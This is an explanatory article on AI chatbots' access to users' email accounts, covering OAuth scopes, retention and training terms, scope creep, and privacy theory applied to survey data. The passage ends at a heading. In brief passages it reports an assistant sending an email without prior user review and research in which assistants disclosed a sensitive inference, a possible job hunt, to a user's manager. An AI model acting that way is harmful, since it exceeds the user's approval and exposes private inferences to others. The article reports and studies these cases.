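# Scope creep in AI assistant permissions: why requests for access to email and other accounts change how users judge a chatbot

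## What an AI assistant asks for when it asks for your email

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are general-purpose consumer chatbots that use a language model to answer typed questions and requests. The companies behind them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft) now also invite users to connect other accounts, mainly email, calendars and stored files, so that the assistant can look things up and sometimes act there. This link is called a connector, though OpenAI's current menus use the words "plugin" and "app". Some people who will tell a chatbot about their health or their marriage refuse to connect their inbox, and the request leads some people to see the chatbot as a collector of their data. How reasonable these reactions are depends partly on what a connection lets the company do.

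Without a connector, an assistant has little information about the person using it. It has general knowledge from its training, the text of the conversation, and, if the product has a memory feature, notes from earlier conversations. The product may also collect other data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that the company always collects location data from Gemini users, by default a general area taken from the internet address or from the home and work addresses in the Google Account. Users still mostly decide, sentence by sentence, what to disclose. But a mailbox holds years of material written for other reasons, much of it by other people, and nobody rereads it all before granting access.

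### One connection, step by step

*I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT* (Singh, 2026) describes the process as it stood in December 2026. The user opens "Plugins" in the ChatGPT app, where Gmail is usually suggested, and taps a plus sign. The app then opens Google's own login page, where the user enters the password. This step uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password, so OpenAI never receives it.

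Google next shows a consent screen listing the permissions that the outside company wants. Each line corresponds to one or more permission scopes, which are named sets of operations. For example, the scope "drive.readonly", which Anthropic cites in its setup documentation, lets an app read files in Google Drive but not change them. Different kinds of data have separate scopes, so after giving ChatGPT access to Gmail, Singh had to repeat the whole process for Calendar, Contacts and Drive. But a scope for reading mail covers the whole mailbox, and the user can't narrow it to the one thread about a late delivery. The maker's choice of scopes therefore largely determines how far the access exceeds the task.

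If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's company sends with each later request to Gmail. Whoever holds the token can do what the scopes allow until it expires or someone revokes it, even when the user is not at the keyboard. According to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026), Google used to treat a valid token as evidence of the user's intention, but no longer thinks that is enough when AI software moves between mail, documents and cloud services by itself.

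Now suppose the user asks what a furniture company last promised about a botched installation. The model does not contain the mailbox. It writes a search query, ChatGPT sends the query to Gmail with the token, Gmail returns the matching messages, and ChatGPT places their text in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it writes its next reply. At that point an email is the same sort of input as a sentence the user typed. (An ordinary connection does not automatically create a synced index of the account, as OpenAI stated in August 2026, so this is retrieval on demand and not a wholesale copy.)

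ChatGPT may also send data to the service a user connects. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists relevant parts of the conversation, existing memories where permitted, and the user's IP address and approximate location. The data sent varies by service, and each service handles it under its own privacy policy.

After the reply, whatever the model quoted or summarised from the mail remains in the chat history. Anthropic says in *Use Google Workspace connectors* that it keeps retrieved data on its servers with the associated chat, so deleting the chat deletes the data. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons. If a ChatGPT user has Memory on, which carries facts from one conversation into the next, details from Gmail can also help personalise later replies,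 although OpenAI blocks new memories from some sources and some kinds of task.

A user can end the connection by disconnecting Gmail in the assistant's settings or by deleting the link from the Google Account's list of connections. Either step stops future access but does not take back data already shared. OpenAI warns that chats and saved memories remain after a disconnection and must be deleted separately. Google likewise warns that information from a disconnected app stays in past Gemini chats, and that Gemini can find it in the app again if the user deletes only the chats.

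OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that control when ChatGPT must ask for approval. "Always ask" requires approval even before reading. Looser settings let ChatGPT read freely or take actions that OpenAI rates as low-risk, and "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts, removes the approval prompts altogether. Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest leaves the access granted through Google unchanged, and OpenAI still holds a working token, though users can easily mistake the change for revoking access. An assistant's use of a mailbox is therefore limited by the permissions the user granted on Google's consent screen and, within those permissions, by settings that the assistant's maker administers and can redesign.

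### Who runs the assistant and who holds the mail

When someone connects ChatGPT or Claude to Gmail, copies of the relevant messages go from Google, which stores the mail, to the company that runs the assistant. With the Gemini app, Google runs both the mail service and the assistant. Gmail also has built-in Gemini features that summarise or draft mail within Gmail. The terms of these three arrangements differ considerably, though they can look similar on a phone.

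**Outside assistants.** Neither ChatGPT nor Claude accesses a mailbox until the user connects it. After that, the user doesn't have to tell either one to use it each time. BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT "will automatically reference them when relevant", so the user doesn't have to select Gmail for each question. Anthropic promises that Claude will access the mailbox only when a question or request needs it, and will retrieve the minimum. Eligible ChatGPT users can also set up a task that runs whenever a new message arrives from a certain sender or with a certain subject, and ChatGPT can use connected accounts to suggest prompts before the user has asked anything.

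Both products can do more than read email. Singh has ChatGPT draft replies, then edits and sends them, and OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. Claude can send, reply to and forward emails, but by default the user must approve each message. On Anthropic's plans for teams and businesses, the account's owners decide whether members can skip that approval.

On training, the headline promise from both companies is no, and the exceptions need reading. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, except where the user submits the conversation as feedback, pastes or uploads the material by hand, or where the data is "included in ChatGPT's response". That last exception is wide, since the point of connecting Gmail is to get responses with the contents of emails in them. A user can close it by switching off the setting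 called "Improve the model for everyone". By November 2026 OpenAI had added a promise not to use the data for advertising, but it put the promise into the same sentence, so that, as worded, the exceptions attach to advertising too. (Whether OpenAI means that is another matter.)

Anthropic's policy is much the same. It does not train on connector data, but if a consumer has allowed training on chats, pasted text and any of Claude's replies that include specific information from the mailbox may be used for training. Anthropic describes this as the user's choice, but *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the setting is on unless the user opts out. Neither company discusses human reviewers on its page about Google connections, but Google's policy for outside developers generally prohibits human access to Workspace data, with narrow exceptions such as security,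 legal compliance and improvements the user has consented to.

Microsoft's Copilot belongs in this group when it connects to Gmail, an integration that Fortune mentioned in its coverage of Google's rival product.

Google launched Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail and other Google services, on 14 January 2026 as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. Gemini could already fetch an email on request. The new feature lets it combine Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search history and draw conclusions across them. Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president who announced the feature, gives an example from a queue at a tyre shop in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Gemini found the family's road trips in Photos and suggested tyres suited to them, then took the van's number plate from a picture and identified its exact trim from Gmail.

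Personal Intelligence is off until the user turns it on. A card in the app offers "Get started", and then a choice of "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect". As of March 2026, Google also required other settings: Keep Activity for the whole feature, smart features for Gmail, Web & App Activity for search data, YouTube History for YouTube and, for Photos, face grouping with the user's own face identified. Once the user has connected, personalisation is on in every new chat, and the user has to switch it off in each one.

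When Keep Activity is on, Google saves Gemini chats, trains its models on them and passes a portion to human reviewers. As of October 2026, users who turn it off can't connect Gemini to Gmail or use it to search their mail. ChatGPT and Claude users can decline training and still connect a mailbox.

Woodward wrote at the launch that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox", and that Google trains on limited information such as prompts and responses, after filtering out or obscuring personal data. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* is more specific. When Gemini uses someone's mail to answer a question, it works from summaries, excerpts and inferences, and Google trains on those. If an email is short or especially relevant, the summary "may just be the email".

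Both statements can be true, because engineers distinguish between an inbox and an excerpt from it that ends up in a chat. That distinction means little to someone whose two-line message from a clinic was the excerpt.

Human reviewers see the same kinds of material. Google first disconnects it from the user's account and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It deletes unreviewed chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Google also states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will say so clearly if that changes. It advises users not to connect apps that contain confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which would rule out most mailboxes.

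Woodward's main argument is that the data "already lives at Google", so the user sends nothing sensitive to a new company. This is correct, and it is an advantage over ChatGPT and Claude for users who worry about how many companies hold copies of their data. It helps less with worries about how the data is used. Google's stated purposes for the connected data include insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world" and, for Photos, linking the user's face with places and times.

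The terms are stricter for Gemini inside Gmail. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google commits not to train generative models on the content these features work with, and not to store prompts or outputs without permission. eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* reports a similar assurance that the model handles only the current request and retains nothing afterwards.

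However, Shein (2026), in *1.8 Billion Gmail Users May Want to Check This AI Privacy Setting*, relays a report that Gmail's smart features are "likely" on by default, an issue over which users have sued Google. The strict terms also apply only inside the mail program. If a user shares the same email with the Gemini app, the app's terms apply and Google may use the email for training, even though the company and brand name are the same.

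### When the access grows

What an AI assistant can do in an email account can change after the user connects it. In July 2026 Anthropic stated in its documentation that "Claude reads and searches email only" and could not create, send or modify messages. In August it added sending. By the end of the year, Anthropic's *Gmail* page listed 24 tools that Claude could use in a mailbox. Six of them only search, read or list. The other 18 create drafts, apply labels, set up filters, move mail to the trash, mark it as spam, or send, reply to and forward messages.

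Reports of the August change differ on whether Claude needs approval by default before sending an email. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* describes a user asking for a reply and Claude sending it without showing it to the user first, whereas Anthropic's help page lists approval as the default. Anthropic may have made approval the default after launch, or 9to5Google may have been using a setting that doesn't require it.

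Scope creep is the growth of a product's access or uses beyond what the user signed up for. If someone connected Claude to their email in July to find old receipts, and in September it could write to their employer, that is a fair example, even with an approval step in between. Someone who had been waiting for Claude to send mail would call the same update an improvement, so whether it counts as scope creep depends on what each user signed up for.

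Users can see some of this growth, because a new feature that needs a new permission scope sends them back through Google's consent screen, as OpenAI tells them to expect. But a company can also find a new use for a scope the user has already granted, and then Google doesn't ask for permission again. ChatGPT's suggested prompts, for example, can draw on reading access that the user gave for answering questions. Google was more careful than it had to be when it introduced Personal Intelligence. People who had already linked Gmail to Gemini kept basic retrieval until they chose the new feature, and starting the setup switched off their old links and made them choose again.

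Two older principles help in judging how much growth in access is acceptable. Least privilege, from computer security, is the rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Purpose limitation, from data protection law, is the rule that an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one.

Google's terms for other companies now include something close to both. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reports that from 1 February 2027 any AI agent must reach Gmail through dedicated servers that Google runs. The generally available Gmail server lets an agent search, read, label and draft emails. Only selected partners can have their agents send them, and Google has not explained how it selects those partners. Anthropic's connector already advertises sending. Outside companies may process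 the data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks" and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can limit how long they keep indexes and user profiles built from the data to 30 days, and it forbids them to train on the data. It is unclear how that ban will affect the exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic keep for mailbox contents in a chatbot's replies. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could complicate building agents. Google's own Gemini app would not meet the new rules, because it trains on excerpts and keeps reviewed chats for three years.

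## Why the same assistant can look different after the request

When ChatGPT first offers to connect Gmail, OpenAI has not yet read any of the user's email. The program is the same one the user was happily talking to a minute earlier, and the same company runs it. If the user's opinion of it drops, they may be judging what the access would do, or they may have taken the request as evidence of what OpenAI wants. Both can be true of one person, which makes this hard to study. Privacy scholars have written a great deal that is relevant to the access, but less about the request.

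### One secret, two routes to the assistant

In the theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, who works on information science at Cornell Tech, privacy depends on whether personal information moves by the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine, family life or banking. The theory doesn't treat the movement itself as wrong, since social life depends on it. By contrast, people often talk about privacy as if it meant secrecy, so that whatever someone has told a company is no longer private from it. On that view, a user who confides in a chatbot and then guards their inbox is being inconsistent.

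*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) explains that each norm has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "required by law" or "for sale". Nissenbaum's example of a change that people overlook is a video camera in a street. The camera removes reciprocity, because people in the street can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching through the camera. Its defenders overlook this when they argue that any passer-by could see the same things.

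Suppose someone has a gambling debt that they told their sister about in an email two years ago. Last month they told ChatGPT about the debt and asked for a repayment plan. Now they connect Gmail and ask for help with a household budget, and ChatGPT's search brings up the old email.

| Parameter | Typed into the chat | Emailed to the sister | Retrieved from the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user | The user, and the sister if she replied |
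| Sender | The user | The user | Google, answering ChatGPT's query |
| Recipient | OpenAI | The sister | OpenAI |
| Information type | A debt, as the user chose to put it | A debt, as one tells family | The family version, with its date and thread |
| Transmission principle | On purpose, to get an answer | In confidence | Under a general permission, when the software finds it relevant |

When the assistant retrieves news of the debt from email instead of getting it from the user in the chat, the sender and the transmission principle both change. The user no longer chooses when to disclose the debt or how to word it. The recipient is also different from that of the original email. Someone who thinks of privacy as secrecy will see no loss, because OpenAI receives the news whether it comes from the chat or the email.

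Nissenbaum describes recipients by the capacity in which they act, and a company that reads mail to give advice acts in a different capacity from one that stores it. So the recipient changes when Gemini reads a user's mail, even though Google already holds it. Google's argument that the data is already on its servers doesn't address this change.

Did the user not consent, though? They did, and for Nissenbaum consent is one transmission principle among many. She objects to the "notice and choice" approach, in which a company has respected privacy as long as it told people something and let them refuse. (The sister consented to nothing, and her legal position is a separate matter.)

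Nissenbaum presumes in favour of settled norms, but a practice that breaks one can still be justified. She compares the old and new practices by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Some retrievals are justified on these grounds. If an assistant finds a furniture company's email about a delivery so that the customer can hold the company to its word, it serves the purpose of the message. Retrieving the email to the sister is harder to justify. Contextual integrity therefore allows a separate judgement for each message, but Google's consent screen offers a single choice for the whole mailbox, so someone who minds about five threads out of forty thousand has to refuse access to all of them or none.

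The evidence that this describes real people is mixed. Nissenbaum cites two large vignette studies, in which people judge short scenarios whose details the researchers vary, and reports that participants showed a refined grasp of all five parameters. But in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details shifted ChatGPT users' ratings, while the recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Their scenarios were about chats going out to recipients such as hospitals and insurance companies, not mail coming in. Consent is a transmission principle, which is one of the five parameters, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but a theory with five parameters should find support for more than one.

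### What the records reveal together

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, has a different reason to worry about a connected mailbox, and it applies even if every email is harmless. He calls it aggregation. *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (Solove, 2011) gives the example of a person who buys a book about cancer, which shows only an interest in the disease, and a wig, which people buy for all sorts of reasons. Anyone who sees both purchases can infer that the person is having chemotherapy. Solove writes that the person might not mind others knowing, but would want to have the choice.

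He was arguing about government databases, but the logic carries over to an assistant. Take three records:

- a receipt in Gmail for a storage unit, rented for three months;
- a calendar entry that reads "10.00 Hartley & Moss, bring ID", where Hartley & Moss is a firm of solicitors;
- a question typed into the chatbot some weeks ago about what happens to a joint bank account when one holder wants to close it.

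Taken together, a storage rental, a solicitor's appointment and a question to a chatbot can look as if the user is preparing to leave a marriage, perhaps before telling their spouse. Each has ordinary explanations on its own, since people also rent storage when they redecorate, see solicitors about wills and house sales, and ask chatbots about anything.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define this pattern by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single record is enough to support it, and some combination of two or more is. In their example, an assistant preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a search for "non-compete validity". It then sends the user's manager a report that mentions a possible job hunt, though nobody hacked anything or gave a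 malicious instruction. The researchers ran six AI models on 1,000 invented tasks of this kind. On average, the models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and disclosed the unneeded conclusion in 88.6 percent. The researchers had planted the revealing fragments in records that each task required, so the 88.6 percent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users face this situation.

The consent process doesn't warn users about what their accounts reveal in combination. Google, for example, describes Gmail and Calendar permissions separately, so a user can think carefully about each and still not consider what they reveal together. Qiao and colleagues point out that controlling access tool by tool does little about this problem, because it also treats each tool separately.

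Access to email can also make earlier conversations more revealing. The question about the joint account was safe to type when the chatbot had nothing to combine it with. If the assistant can still draw on old chats, connecting Gmail makes that question more revealing than it was when the user asked it. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces a passage in which Solove makes a similar point, that aggregated data can show "new facts about a person that she did not expect would be known". So it makes sense for a user to start feeling uneasy about past conversations when asked for their email.

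The conclusion that the user is separating may be wrong. Perhaps the user's father has died, the storage unit holds his furniture, the solicitors are handling the estate, and the joint account belonged to him and the user's mother. Solove calls this kind of error distortion and gives the example of a novelist who buys books on making methamphetamine. If the assistant opened its budgeting advice with sympathy about a separation, the remark would be mistaken as well as intrusive.

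Nissenbaum raises a similar worry with a different argument. She discusses Target, the American retailer that worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. She thinks it more sensible to let the stricter norms about pregnancy limit what a shop may do with data about vitamins and toiletries than to accept the usual defence, that a company entitled to the shopping records is entitled to whatever it can infer from them.

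Aggregation does not fully explain what users feel at the moment of the request, because it works on records that people consider trivial. Few users will have worked out what a storage receipt and a solicitor's appointment could reveal together before they tap "Not now". Brookings' *Databuse* argues that most such data is sensitive only in aggregate, so people think little of giving it away. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), which examines AI agents that investigate people across public websites, likewise defines its most serious category as information that exists in no single source.

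In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them the results. Participants were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 3.17 when an inference was intrusive but expected, and 1.74 when it was intrusive and surprising. In the second case, people objected less to what the system had concluded than to how it could have known. These groups are small (12 and 23 inferences), and people who agree to share their chat history with a research tool are probably not the most guarded. Still, Solove would expect people to be surprised by conclusions drawn from their own scattered remarks.

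### When growth counts as creep

Solove also observes that people usually lose privacy gradually. A government collects phone numbers, then some calls, then bank records, and people accept each step because it is small. Writers on technology call this kind of expansion function creep, usually without defining the term.

In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system without people noticing, and is open to dispute for that reason. The system must have a proper purpose, and the change must make it a different kind of system, not just a bigger one. People must also miss the change because it looks like one more step in the same direction. In an earlier version of the article, Koops adds that this failure to notice separates function creep from innovation, because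 nobody has acknowledged that the change is big enough to need discussing.

By that definition, the first request for email is a poor example, because the user clearly sees a card with a button and then a consent screen from another company. It seems a stretch to argue that users see the button but miss the transformation, even though ChatGPT's menu offers Gmail as one plugin among others and doesn't mark the point at which a program that answers questions becomes one that reads correspondence. Koops's concept better fits what comes later, such as ChatGPT's suggested prompts, which draw on access the user has already granted. The user may not register that anything has changed in kind. Scope creep is the wider term, and includes growth that a company announces openly.

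Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, thinks the idea of scope creep rests on a mistake. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, he argues that companies build algorithmic systems in order to repurpose them, so it is naive to treat each new use as a departure from a fixed function. The objection is especially strong for AI assistants, because their makers sell them as good for nearly everything and it is unclear what the proper activity of a general-purpose chatbot is.

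Users probably decide for themselves what an assistant is for and judge it by that purpose. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Twelve of the 18 participants objected in this way to inferences that fell outside what they considered their main use of the product, although OpenAI had never promised any of them a tool only for work.

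### What a request suggests about the asker

Kornweitz describes a case in which people changed their minds about a system even though no data had been shared. The UN World Food Programme, which records aid recipients' biometric data, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence company, to improve its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria became afraid that the Assad government might punish them if it came to believe they were supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme maintained that Palantir had no access to the recipients' data, but this didn't address the workers' concern about what the partnership suggested the system might be for.

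A request for email access can work the same way. An assistant needs the mailbox to answer a question about a late delivery, so asking for access reveals nothing about the company's motives. But when someone asks for a limerick and the assistant asks to connect to Gmail, the task doesn't explain the request, so the user looks for another reason.

Suppose a user initially sees a 20 percent chance that the company wants people's mail for its own purposes. Suppose also that a company with such purposes would show the invitation after a limerick 60 percent of the time, and a company without them 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the user should now raise the estimate to 60 percent, or 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). After the question about the delivery, both companies would be about equally likely to ask, so the estimate would stay at about 20 percent.

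The figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to one of them. Companies also advertise new features at random moments simply because they want people to find them. If a company with no further purpose would show the card 40 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to about 27 percent. So the inference is sound in form but easy to overdo, and a user who knows how software companies promote things should be less alarmed than one who doesn't. (Nor is the suspicion always wrong. Google does train its models on excerpts from mail that Gemini has used.)

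There is little direct evidence that users reason like this. The closest example in Monteiro and colleagues' interviews is a participant who accepted an inference about her planning habits as accurate, then wondered, "Why it would want to know that." Half of the participants similarly questioned whether the system needed to know something. But they were reacting to inferences from chats, not to a request for access.

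### The companion and the aggregator

How far an unneeded request lowers a user's opinion probably depends on how they saw the assistant before. Some see it as a bounded companion, which knows only what they tell it in conversation, unlike a data aggregator, which combines records about a person from several sources into one profile. The companion view is easy to form when the assistant answers in full sentences and asks how an interview went, but the limit on what it knows was always partly imaginary, because assistants can also use location data and memory features.

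Microsoft has marketed Copilot as an AI companion. The norms associated with that word are mostly what Nissenbaum calls transmission principles. People tell a companion things in confidence, and they choose when to do so. A human companion who asked for someone's email password in order to be more helpful would seem very odd. Google's stated aim of gaining insights about "people in your world" belongs to a different relationship, and the phrase strongly suggests a profile.

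The request could also have the opposite effect. Someone who already feels close to an assistant may want it to know more about them, and may see the request as an offer of better company. The contrast should matter least to people who use a chatbot for spreadsheets.

One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants seems to have gone through the shift during the session, becoming aware of the company behind the chatbot. The tool showed her an inference about how she persevered under strain, drawn from what she had written about caregiving and coursework, and she said, "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI." No connector was involved, which suggests that seeing a little of the accumulated record can be enough to prompt the shift.

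The group as a whole didn't share her view. Participants rated their comfort with the AI platform using such inferences at 3.75 out of 5, against 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for third parties that take actions. They saw the platform as a partner they had agreed to deal with, and the others as unknown or extractive. This is evidence against the idea that a single surprise would make users see ChatGPT as a data broker. But the tool used only chats that participants had typed themselves, which fell within the agreement they thought they had made, whereas the contents of a mailbox would not have.

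### Accounts in which the relationship stays the same

Economically minded researchers explain refusals more simply. In the privacy calculus, people weigh the benefit of disclosing something against the risk and disclose it if the benefit is larger. By this account, a user who talks about their marriage but won't connect Gmail is consistent, because the conversation helps a great deal, while the connector would save a few minutes and expose years of mail. The same person would accept the connector if it were useful enough, and wouldn't resent the request in the meantime.

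Some people do describe weighing benefits against privacy in this way. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants said that help with writing emails mattered more to them than the intrusion on their personal boundaries, and that they were comfortable because they had made that choice. Applying the calculus also requires no speculation about companions.

The calculus is weak on costs, because people can't easily estimate them. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) argues that machine learning can draw insights from data that seems innocuous or irrelevant, so individuals can't anticipate which of their data needs protecting. Nobody can judge the risk of sharing the storage receipt without knowing what other data it will be combined with. Solove has lost faith in individual choice for related reasons. On the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, he quotes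 an article he wrote with Woodrow Hartzog, which warns that people who get control over their data will willingly cede it to large organisations, even when that harms them. These are objections to the calculus as a guide to good decisions, and people may well still weigh costs and benefits, even if they do it badly.

A more damaging problem is that the calculus can explain almost any result. Tran and colleagues asked people whether they would give a chatbot access to their email in return for a subscription worth $200 a month, and on average they would not. A defender of the calculus can say that people must see the risk as outweighing the $200. That may be true, but unless someone measures the perceived risk independently, it only restates the refusal.

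Another explanation is based on what could go wrong rather than on a bargain. Tran and colleagues review earlier studies in which chatbot users worried about unauthorised access, about companies selling their chats to data brokers and about whether they could permanently delete anything. Access to a mailbox makes all of these risks more serious, because banks and shops send password-reset links there. Someone can think as well of ChatGPT as before and still not want a working access token for their Gmail to exist on another company's servers.

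Fear of losing control is slightly different from fear of theft. Solove explains it through Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero learns that a court has a file on him but can't find out what is in it or what the court will do with it. He is harmed by being helpless, and would be even if the court kept the file perfectly secure. This fear overlaps with a judgement about the relationship, since people mind being helpless more when they doubt the other party's intentions.

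### Telling the accounts apart

All of these explanations are consistent with many refusals, so counting refusals won't do much to distinguish them. Researchers would have to keep the access the same and change one other factor.

| Account | What should change users' judgement | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual integrity | Whether a fact came from the chat or from an email to someone else | Better security for the same retrieval |
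| Aggregation | A demonstration of what several accounts reveal together | How sensitive each record is alone |
| Function creep | Whether new uses arrive unannounced or after open discussion | The final amount of access |
| Inference to motive | Whether the current task needs the access | Stronger encryption |
| Privacy calculus | A larger benefit | The company's reasons for asking, if the risk stays the same |
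| Security and control | Narrower access, real deletion, easy revocation | Whether the task explains the request |

Some obvious experiments would not help decide between the accounts in the table. If the assistant ran entirely on the user's own phone, acceptance would probably rise, but nearly every account could explain the rise, because the company would no longer receive the mail. Testing the effect of paying users for access would be more informative. In the privacy calculus, a bigger reward can only make the request more acceptable. For Nissenbaum, "for sale" is itself a transmission principle, so offering money for what a sister wrote in confidence might make the request less acceptable. More than one account can also be true. Solove (2026), replying to his critics María Angel and Ryan Calo, still holds that privacy is a family of related problems with no single essence, and a user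 may have several of these problems at once.

The most informative experiment would measure how people use the chat after they refuse the request. If they refused because they saw too little benefit in connecting the account, or because they feared a breach of their mailbox, refusing has settled the matter and they should go on confiding as before. If the request changed what they think the assistant is, they should become more guarded in ordinary conversation, even though its access to their data hasn't changed. This effect should be stronger when the request had nothing to do with what they were asking. The experiment would need a comparison group that sees a privacy reminder but no request, because any mention of data might make people careful for an hour or two.

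## What users say in surveys, and how many have connected an account

In 2025 Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether they would give a chatbot access to their email, and the average answer was close to a flat no. Respondents rated their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, for four kinds of data and two rewards: "more personalized responses and insights" and a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month.

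| Data | Willingness, for personalised replies | Willingness, for the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Only chat history scored above neutral. Offering the subscription raised email's score by about eight points, but email still scored lowest. The offer was weaker than its $200 price suggests, because many respondents would probably never have bought the subscription. About 2 percent paid for ChatGPT Pro, the tier it imitated, and most respondents used the free version. The question also didn't mention a task that required access to the mailbox. Someone trying to hold a furniture company to its promise might have answered differently.

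Tran and colleagues write that respondents "uniformly" rejected these exchanges, but averages can't show that. When the reward was the subscription, the answers about email had a mean of 24.7 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 32.1. If nobody had answered above 50, the standard deviation could have been at most 25. To reach 32.1, at least 8 percent of respondents, or about 24 people, must have answered above 50, the willing side of the scale. More than half must have answered below 50, because otherwise the mean would have been at least 25. The exact size of the minority who didn't refuse is unknown.

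Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their hypotheses, and they warn that the answers were therefore tested less severely than the rest. One of the published numbers must also be wrong. With 300 respondents, a mean of 16.6 and a standard deviation of 23.8 put email about 24 standard errors below neutral, but the published figure is 18.7. Respondents clearly refused email access in either case, but if the error is in the mean, the true value could be about 24, and the subscription would then have made almost no difference.

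### Why email comes last

Respondents were less willing to give up their email than their chats, by 46 points, even though they considered the chats more sensitive. Tran and colleagues had them sort 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity, and 82 percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats ranked above the contents of emails and below texts and phone calls.

Respondents also doubted that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private, with an average score of 40.0, below neutral. Even so, 47 percent had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35 percent had discussed their finances.

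The wording of the questions explains some of the puzzle. Respondents rated the sensitivity of what their emails contain, but the other question was about "access to my email". Access is ongoing and covers the whole archive, and nobody told respondents that it would exclude sending or deleting. A person can find most of their mail dull and still not want a company to have access to the account. But wording can't explain everything, because respondents considered records of the websites they had visited about as sensitive as their chats, yet search history, which is similar, scored 28 points below chat history.

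One simple explanation for the gap is that the company behind the chatbot already holds the chats, so letting the chatbot use them exposes nothing new. Other answers in the survey support this. Respondents were roughly neutral about letting their chat history improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9), but unwilling to let it improve the moderation of their social media (32.6) or the popularity of their posts (26.6). They were less willing to share the same chats when the chats would go somewhere else. The benefits may also matter, since many people don't care how popular their posts are. But the explanation doesn't account for the difference in willingness to share search history and email, since OpenAI held neither.

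It may also matter that users addressed the chats to the chatbot. For *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) ran focus groups with 26 people from a Dutch law faculty about an imagined assistant that would handle cookie requests and similar decisions for them. Participants generally accepted an assistant that worked from preferences they had set themselves, but disagreed about one that would also learn from their behaviour and other personal data. This was a small group discussing a different product, but their distinction between what a person tells an assistant and what it picks up would also separate chats from email. Gemini would be a good test because Google already holds its users' Gmail, but nobody wrote those emails to Gemini. Tran and colleagues asked about chatbots in general, so their results can't separate the effect of a company already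 holding the data from the effect of users having told it to the chatbot.

Email also contains other people's words, which users may feel are not theirs to share. This can explain only part of email's low score, because respondents still scored search history at 34.9, though it contains hardly anything written by others. Concern for other people could explain at most the further 18-point drop from search history to email.

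Concern about security fits the order of the refusals better. Whoever controls a mailbox can reset the passwords to other accounts, and a phone or laptop gives similar access through its apps, but a search history does not give access to other accounts. People seem to guard their credentials closely. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a British survey in which more than 92 percent of people who used chatbots at work said they had never given one a password, a bank account number or a passport number.

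Finally, the survey offers little support for the idea that people object to combining records of any kind. Respondents were close to neutral about giving their chats to a search engine but clearly unwilling to give their searches to a chatbot, even though either would combine the same two histories. The survey is also a poor test of this idea, because its questions didn't mention what a company could infer from the combined records.

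Security and the facts about who holds the chats explain the pattern reasonably well. However, this is an inference from four averages, since Tran and colleagues didn't ask anyone for their reasons.

### Nine thousand judgements about chats going out

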